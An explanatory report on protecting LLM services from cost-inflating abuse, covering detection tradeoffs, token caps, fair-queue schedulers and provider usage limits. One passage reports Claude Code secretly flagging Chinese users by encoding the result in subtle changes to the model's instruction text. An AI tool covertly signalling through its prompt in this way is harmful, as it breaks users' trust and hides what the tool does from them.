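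An operator can act on an alarm without treating it as proof. If each of the 900 correct alarms saves $3 and each of the 9,990 false ones inconveniences an honest user, a response is worthwhile only if the inconvenience costs less than 27 cents per person. A quick email confirmation might meet that standard, but a ban wouldn't.

Stripe recommends matching the response to the risk. Low-risk users notice nothing, and moderate-risk users confirm an email address or phone number. High-risk users can still sign up, but they don't get the valuable part of the offer until they have, for example, logged in from the same device on two days. Stripe argues that a 72-hour delay only mildly inconveniences a real user. That may be true of a referral bonus, but not of a support chatbot, because a customer whose washing machine has just flooded the kitchen needs help right away.

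Delays and checks also help the operator evaluate its detection rules. If most flagged users confirm a phone number and then behave normally, the operator learns that its rule is too strict. A ban provides this information only if the user appeals.

Stripe's guide doesn't include an appeal process, but an operator that bans people because of links between accounts needs one. Someone who shares a network with an abuser can't see the link and may not know what to deny. A useful appeal would tell the user what kind of evidence led to the ban and let a human reviewer reverse it. It would also restore every other account banned through the same false link, so that 30 pupils who share a network don't each have to appeal.

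Abusers can appeal too, so a business that uses a chatbot to handle appeals gives them another model to run at its expense. Vo warns that an AI support desk can become a target. Using a short form and a human reviewer instead takes fewer tokens but costs more in wages. An operator also can't treat the number of successful appeals as its number of mistakes, because many people who lose access to a free service will switch to another one instead of appealing.

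### How much does an operator need to know about its users?

Providers already count tokens for billing. Those counts are enough to find an account that uses far more than it used to, so nobody has to read its conversations. Linking people and comparing their requests takes more data.

| Data | Abuse it can reveal | What it shows about honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | Very expensive requests | How much they use the service |
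| Tokens and times per account | Constant use, or a sudden increase | When they work and sleep |
| Payment, device and network details | Several accounts with one owner | Who they are, and who shares their home or office |
| Text of requests | One task spread over many accounts | What they ask about |

The security case for going beyond metering is strong when attackers spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a data analysis request that seems benign until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Token counts alone might never reveal that coordination. Singh (2026), in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, argues that companies need to detect abuse at sign-up, before the abuser uses any tokens. Singh works for Stripe, which sells a service that does this, but waiting does cost companies money.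 However, a new user has no usage to measure at sign-up, so the operator has to rely on personal details.

Identity checks are the strictest measure. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new users for a government document and a live selfie. Such checks make it much harder to open 300 accounts, but they take anonymity away from honest users, including those who ask a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner because they don't want anyone to know.

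A dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows how monitoring can damage trust even when its purpose is reasonable. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the tool checked for a Chinese time zone and for connections through Chinese web addresses or AI companies. It passed on the result by making tiny changes to the date line in the model's instructions, such as using a different apostrophe. The release notes didn't mention the check. An Anthropic employee called it an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, said the company had since introduced stronger protections, and announced the check's removal.

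Keeping a time-zone check secret makes it harder to evade, because an attacker who knows about it can change the clock. But the user who exposed Claude Code's check argued that skilled attackers could bypass it easily, and called the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust." Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) points out that developers give such a tool access to their files and command line, so they need to know what it does. Alibaba banned the tool. Anthropic could have told users that it collected time zones and connection details to detect resellers, while keeping the exact rule private. Some attackers would have adapted, but they could also adapt once the check was discovered, and the discovery gave honest users a reason to distrust the tool.

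Companies can link more abusive accounts when they share data, but a false link then does more harm. According to Bakouch, Radar uses device fingerprints, network addresses and email domains from past abuse across Stripe's whole network. The voice company ElevenLabs used it to block 2,000 users a day from abusing its free tier. If Stripe's 95% precision applied there, about 100 of the users blocked each day would be honest, and other businesses might wrongly flag them too. WorkOS says it shares general attack patterns between customers but keeps identifying data separate, which limits that risk but also means it recognises fewer repeat abusers.

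Operators can also store less. Stripe suggests hashing device and IP address data at sign-up, which replaces each value with a code that still allows matching. This offers less privacy than it seems to, because there are only about four billion IPv4 addresses, and a computer can hash them all to find the one that matches a code. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents outsiders from doing this, though the operator still could. Deleting the codes after a few months would protect people better, but would also let a patient attacker start again.

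The more the abuse costs a provider, the more user data it can justify using to detect it. A provider facing 25,000 coordinated accounts has good reason to compare their devices, payments and requests, while a shop that loses $3 to an unusually long conversation can count tokens without identifying the visitor.

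## Limits on use that do not depend on detection

An operator can limit how much each user may consume without deciding who is an attacker. The same limit then applies to a visitor who wants to waste the shop's money and to a customer who wants a washing machine. It doesn't prevent an attack, but it puts a ceiling on the damage:

maximum daily loss = accounts × sessions per account per day × cap per session

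Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 accounts, each account can open four sessions a day, and each session can cost the operator at most $0.25. The operator can lose at most 1,000 × 4 × $0.25 = $1,000 a day. If each account costs the attacker $0.10, the attacker can cause that loss for $100. The attacker can also use the accounts again the next day, unless the operator has closed them.

Each row of the table below changes one thing and leaves the rest as they were.

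| Defence | What it changes | Maximum daily loss | Attacker's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original limits | Nothing | $1,000 | $100 |
| Session cap of $0.10 | Cap | $400 | $100 |
| Two sessions a day | Sessions per account | $500 | $100 |
| A model at a tenth of the price, with the same token cap | Cap in dollars | $100 | $100 |
| A charge of $0.05 per session | Operator's net cost per session | $800 | $100, plus $200 a day |
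| A phone check that raises the price of an account to $1 | Accounts the attacker can afford | $100 | $100 |

The formula is only useful if the operator can limit the number of accounts. The appliance shop requires no account, so an attacker can start as many sessions as they like by changing browsers and network addresses. The shop could give anyone a few turns, then ask for an email address or order number.

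### Making a cap hold

A cap fails if the shop adds up the bill only after each reply. A session that has used $0.24 can still start another reply, and a 128,000-token reply from GPT-6 Astra costs $6.40. The software should therefore set aside the highest possible cost of the next reply before the model starts, then return whatever the reply didn't use. It should do the same when one account opens several sessions at once.

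The cap also has to cover reasoning tokens and tool use. A reply limit applies to each of an agent's steps separately, so the operator needs to limit the number of steps too. The operator also has to count the text that tools return, because the model reads it as input.

Limiting the number of turns per conversation saves money even if the visitor starts again immediately. At the illustrative prices used for the 40-turn attack, four ten-turn conversations cost $1.24 without caching, compared with $3.04 for one 40-turn conversation. *Let's burn some Tokens!* suggests offering a new session or a human colleague once a conversation reaches the limit. An honest customer may then have to repeat details such as the size of their kitchen, unless the shop carries over a short summary.

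Caching affects how many turns a dollar cap allows. With the same prices and message lengths, $0.25 pays for 13 turns if the visitor replies quickly, but only seven if the stored text always expires before the next message. A token cap would allow both visitors the same number of turns, but the operator's loss would depend on how quickly they replied. Either kind of cap also limits the damage from an attacker who imitates honest customers.

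### Counting tokens instead of requests

Many services limit requests per minute. This controls resource use poorly, because one request can produce 300 tokens and the next 100,000. ThinkTrap crippled some servers with five to ten requests a minute, a rate many limits would allow.

A limit counted in tokens works like a tank that refills at a steady rate. Suppose each account's tank holds 10,000 tokens and refills at 2,000 an hour. A customer whose exchanges use 500 tokens each can make 20 of them at once, then about four an hour. Somebody who asks for a 10,000-token reply empties the tank and has to wait five hours before asking for another. Over a full day, no account can use more than 10,000 + 24 × 2,000 = 58,000 tokens. The operator limits bursts by setting the tank's size and sustained use by setting the refill rate.

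Usage limits should count input and output tokens differently, because they cost different amounts. An operator that counts them equally has to either set the limit as though every token were output, which penalises people who paste in long documents, or accept a higher maximum loss.

### Charging users and using cheaper models

Charging users makes an attacker pay for some of the damage. If the price covers the operator's cost, an attacker who uses their own money causes the operator no net loss. But an attacker with a stolen card or account passes the charge to somebody else, and few shops could charge customers for asking about a product. Ending free access, as ChatPRD did with its trials, also shuts out honest people who can't pay or don't yet know whether the product is worth paying for.

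Sending simple questions to a cheaper model saves money without refusing anybody. A question about opening hours doesn't need the shop's best model, and the shop can store the answer and reuse it. But an attacker can ask questions that look difficult, so using a cheaper model for simple questions lowers the maximum loss only if the operator also limits use of the expensive one. If the limit is a total in dollars, the maximum loss stays the same, but honest customers get more turns for the same money.

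### A queue that serves whoever has used least

An operator that runs its own machines can also change the order in which it serves people. Many servers answer requests in order of arrival. If a server handles one request at a time and writes 50 tokens a second, an attacker's 100 requests for 2,000-token replies would take it more than an hour. A customer who arrives just after the attacker has to wait that long.

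Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed a queue called the Virtual Token Counter (VTC). It works as follows:

1. The server keeps a counter for each user, starting at zero.
2. When there is room for another request, the server takes the oldest one from the waiting user with the lowest counter, and adds one unit to that user's counter for each input token.
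3. While the model writes, the server adds two units for each output token. It doesn't need to know the length of the reply in advance.
4. When a user with nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises their counter to the lowest counter among the users already waiting, if it was below that.

Suppose an attacker and a customer both always have requests waiting, and the server handles one request at a time. Each request has 100 input tokens. The attacker's replies are 2,000 tokens long, so each attacker request adds 100 + 2 × 2,000 = 4,100 units. The customer's replies are 200 tokens long, so each customer request adds 500 units.

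| Requests served | Attacker's counter | Customer's counter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One from the attacker | 4,100 | 0 |
| Nine from the customer | 4,100 | 4,500 |
| One from the attacker | 8,200 | 4,500 |
| Eight from the customer | 8,200 | 8,500 |

The customer has received 17 replies and the attacker two, but both have used about the same amount of service. If the server had alternated between them, the customer would have received two replies. The attacker gains nothing by submitting 100 more requests, because they all add to the same counter.

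The fourth rule prevents people from saving up service. Suppose the customer now leaves, and the server handles ten more of the attacker's requests, which brings the attacker's counter to 49,200. When the customer returns, the server raises their counter from 8,500 to 49,200. Without this rule, the customer would receive 82 replies in a row before the attacker got another. An attacker could exploit that by leaving accounts idle and then using them all at once.

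### What the queue guarantees

A real server works on many requests together, so one user can get ahead before the counters catch up. Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on that lead. For any two users who both have requests waiting throughout some period:

difference in service ≤ 2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × M)

M is the number of tokens that fit in the memory for running requests. In the main tests, M was 10,000 and the output weight was 2, so the difference could not exceed 40,000 units, or 20,000 output tokens, however long the period lasted.

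The proof depends on the counters staying close together. The server admits new requests only from the user with the lowest counter, so a user can get ahead only by the amount counted for one input or for the output from requests already running. Two waiting users' counters can differ by at most the larger of these amounts. A waiting user's service during a period equals the growth of their counter, and the gap between two counters can be at its maximum in one direction at the start and in the other direction at the end, which gives the factor of two. Sheng and colleagues also showed that no queue that keeps the server busy and never interrupts a running reply can guarantee a difference in service below half VTC's usual limit.

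The VTC test used a small Llama model and ten minutes of traffic based on records from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. It treated 27 models on that site as the users, and a few of them received far more requests than the rest. The service gap in the table measures how much less service users received than the best-served user, excluding service they never asked for.

| Method | Average service gap | Largest service gap | Tokens per second |
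|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| VTC | 252 | 368 | 779 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 196 | 447 | 694 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 694 | 747 |

The strictest request limit produced the smallest gap, but only by rejecting so many requests that the server handled less than half as many tokens. VTC roughly halved the largest gap with no loss of speed. In another test, the response time of a user who sent 30 requests a minute barely changed as another user's request rate rose well past half the server's capacity.

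VTC keeps the server working whenever a request is waiting, so it doesn't reduce total computation. When no one else is sending requests, an attacker can use the whole server. That costs little extra if the operator owns the machine, but an operator that pays a provider by the token still needs a cap.

The larger weakness is that VTC shares service between accounts. With 100 honest users constantly waiting, an attacker with one account gets about 1% of the service, but one with 900 accounts gets 90%. At $0.10 each, those accounts cost $90. They also lengthen the maximum wait that VTC guarantees for a light user's next request. That limit is proportional to the number of other active accounts, so it is ten times longer with 1,000 others than with 100.

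Wang and colleagues, whose attack fills a server's memory, similarly conclude that limits per account do little when the attacker spreads requests over many identities. They expect fair queues to remove most of the delay caused by long requests at the front of the queue, although requests already running would still slow other users. A limit on each user's memory and a hard cap on output would also help. They warn that enforcing fairness too aggressively can keep honest users with long documents from being served.

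### Later fair queues

Later researchers have mostly tried to make such queues more efficient or to measure service more accurately. When VTC switches between users, it can waste work because the server may discard stored text that it could have reused for the next request. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) describes a scheduler that considers stored text when choosing the next request. This scheduler processed up to 2.87 times as many tokens as VTC in the same time.

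*Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (2024) presents FairServe, which gives priority to people in the middle of an interaction and separately throttles abusive users. Under FairServe, 0.93% of users waited in a queue. The ratios the paper reports imply about 10% under VTC and 86% under a request limit.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of how much computing a request uses. A few long requests and many short ones can contain the same number of tokens but occupy the processor very differently. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines two counters, one for what the user receives and one for how the request uses the machine. Compared with VTC, it processed up to 1.3 times as many tokens in the same time and cut the wait for the first token by up to 60%.

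Part of the Equinox design could favour an attacker, though. The first counter rises with each request by:

(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1 × (waiting time + predicted running time))

The division compensates people for waiting, but it also reduces the count for requests that take a long time to run. If the times are in seconds and the server writes 50 tokens a second, a 200-token reply to a 100-token message adds 643 units, while a 2,000-token reply adds 1,620. Ten times the output therefore counts only about 2.5 times as much. The second counter also affects the order, so the formula alone doesn't show how much an attacker would gain.

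The newest of these systems, Duru, is designed for agents. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much sharing a server slows down a whole task. Suppose a task would take 10 minutes alone but takes 60 because two other tasks are using the same processor. With equal sharing it would have taken 30 minutes, so it took twice as long as it should have. Duru gives priority to tasks that have fallen behind their fair share. Among the worst-served 1% of tasks, it reduced this excess delay by an average of 44.4%, while total output ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of the best existing system's.

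Duru divides capacity between tasks, so a user gets no extra capacity by splitting one task among several agents, but can get ten shares by starting ten separate tasks. An operator worried about abuse would also need to limit how many tasks each account can run at once.

### What shorter answers cost

The simplest way to use fewer tokens is to ask the model to be brief, though unlike a cap, this does not guarantee a short reply. Feiglin and colleagues added a fixed reminder to the BenchOverflow requests, asking for a concise and precise response without unnecessary elaboration. Replies became shorter for most kinds of request, and models mostly stopped promising a short version and then writing thousands of tokens. The reminder worked less well on requests for token-heavy text, and GPT-5 still wrote many long replies.

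They then tried the reminder on 100 ordinary prompts, with four replies to each, and had a language model judge whether each reply answered the question fully, partly or not at all.

| Model | Full answers, normal | Full answers, with reminder | Average tokens, normal | Average tokens, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2% | 94.2% | 1,933 | 1,365 |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% | 76.8% | 310 | 112 |
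| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 54.8% | 647 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 47.0% | 465 | 150 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8% | 45.5% | 1,301 | 152 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.2% | 32.8% | 950 | 70 |

GPT-5 wrote 29% less with no sign of worse answers. Its one-point improvement amounts to four replies in 400, too few to mean much. Gemini wrote 92% less and fully answered far fewer questions. Most of the lost full answers became partial ones. The share of partial answers rose from 6.5% to 44%, while failures to answer rose only from 0.2% to 1.3%. Feiglin and colleagues suggest that the models mainly left out supporting detail. Some users may prefer that, and the judge may have penalized missing detail more than a customer would.

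The reminder's saving looks small beside the loss of quality. At $15 per million output tokens, the reminder saves about 89 cents per 100 Gemini answers but replaces 38 full answers with worse ones. This works out to 2.3 cents for each full answer lost, and the figure for Claude Sonnet is almost the same. An operator should therefore test the reminder on its own model before using it for everyone.

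### Cut-off answers and heavy honest users

A hard cap can do more harm to an individual answer than a reminder, because it can stop the model mid-answer. A teacher who asks for 20 worked problems of 200 tokens each needs 4,000 tokens. With a cap of 2,500, the reply ends halfway through the 13th problem. The teacher may then ask for the whole set again, and the operator pays for a second reply that is also cut off. Telling the model about the limit would let it write 12 complete problems and offer to continue. An attacker could accept the offer too, but the next reply would count towards the same session cap.

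Session caps mostly affect people who use the service heavily. A $0.25 cap interrupts all of the shop's thorough customers, the 3% (297 people a day) whose sessions average $1. If one in ten of them then abandons a purchase that would have earned the shop $50, the shop loses $1,485 a day. The shortened conversations save it $223, for a net loss of $1,262 a day.

A $3 cap would spare nearly all these customers, but the attacker with 1,000 accounts could then do $12,000 of damage a day instead of $1,000. The stricter cap is worth its cost only if such attacks happen more than about once every nine days. A shop that has never had one would do better with the $3 cap, which it could lower for everyone when total spending rises unusually fast.

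### When the spending limit causes the outage

A spending alarm warns the operator but doesn't limit the loss until somebody acts. The Google Cloud customer who reported an $82,314 bill after two days of stolen use was losing about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, if an alarm went off at midnight and nobody read it until 8 a.m., the customer would lose another $13,700.

An automatic cut-off acts immediately, but one that covers the whole service also stops honest use. Suppose the shop's 9,900 honest conversations a day cost 12 cents each, or $1,188 in total, and the shop switches its chatbot off once the day's bill reaches $1,500. Just after midnight, the attacker uses all 1,000 accounts and adds $1,000 to the bill. The remaining $500 lasts until about 10 a.m. if customers arrive evenly through the day. The chatbot is then off for 14 hours, so the shop saves $688 but turns away about 5,700 customers.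 The attacker has paid $100.

The shop could instead respond in stages. At $1,300 it might alert its staff and stop anonymous visitors from starting long conversations. At $1,400 it might move everyone to a model that costs a tenth as much, which could serve the 5,700 customers for about $69. It could also set aside part of the budget for people with an order number, so strangers can't use it up. A final cut-off still makes sense in case everything else fails, but it should be high enough that an attacker can't reach it cheaply.

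### OWASP's advice

In August, OWASP (2026), a community that publishes widely used security guidance, released a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks to LLM applications. The category "Unbounded Consumption" covers much of the abuse that these limits are meant to contain. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the entry in the previous edition, defines it as letting users run a model excessively and without control. The definition also covers copying a model by collecting its answers, which goes beyond resource abuse. The entry recommends limits on requests per user, timeouts, limits on queued actions, and designs that keep part of the service running under heavy load.

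Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the category rose from tenth to sixth in the new edition, and that its emphasis moved from denial of service to the gap between what an attack costs the attacker and what it costs the target. Invicti quotes a warning about "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves." The entry now describes limits on request counts alone as insufficient and recommends spending caps, token-based cost controls and automatic cut-offs for agents.

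The higher rank doesn't show how common these attacks are. For the first time, OWASP compared its members' opinions with 7,714 recorded incidents, but a vote still determined three quarters of the ranking.

### Anthropic's usage limits

In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, in addition to an existing limit that reset every five hours. A week contains about 33 five-hour periods, so somebody who works hard with Claude for ten of them uses less than a third of what a program running day and night can use. The five-hour limit is the same for both, but a weekly limit can restrict the program without affecting the person.

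Anthropic told subscribers in an email, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, that account sharing, resale and continuous background use were straining capacity for everyone. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Anthropic called some of the continuous uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable them, but that a few were very costly. One subscriber on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model, at least 100 times the fee. Anthropic named both rule-breakers and enthusiastic customers as reasons for the weekly limits, which applied equally to both.

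Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, which could still mean up to 50,000 people per million. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports complaints that the company was punishing many people for the actions of a few.

The current system is more flexible. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, most paid plans still have five-hour and weekly limits, but verified subscribers to Ultra have no five-hour limit. Max and Ultra also have a separate weekly limit for Fable, whose list price per token is twice that of Opus 5.5. Subscribers who reach a limit can pay for further use instead of waiting. This suits heavy, honest users who can afford it, and an attacker has to pay to do more damage.

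Usage limits depend on computing capacity as well as on misuse. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic announced that it was doubling the five-hour limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, and ending a reduction at peak hours because it had secured more computing power. It also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from May to July 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). Higher limits help honest heavy users, but they also let each abusive account consume more.
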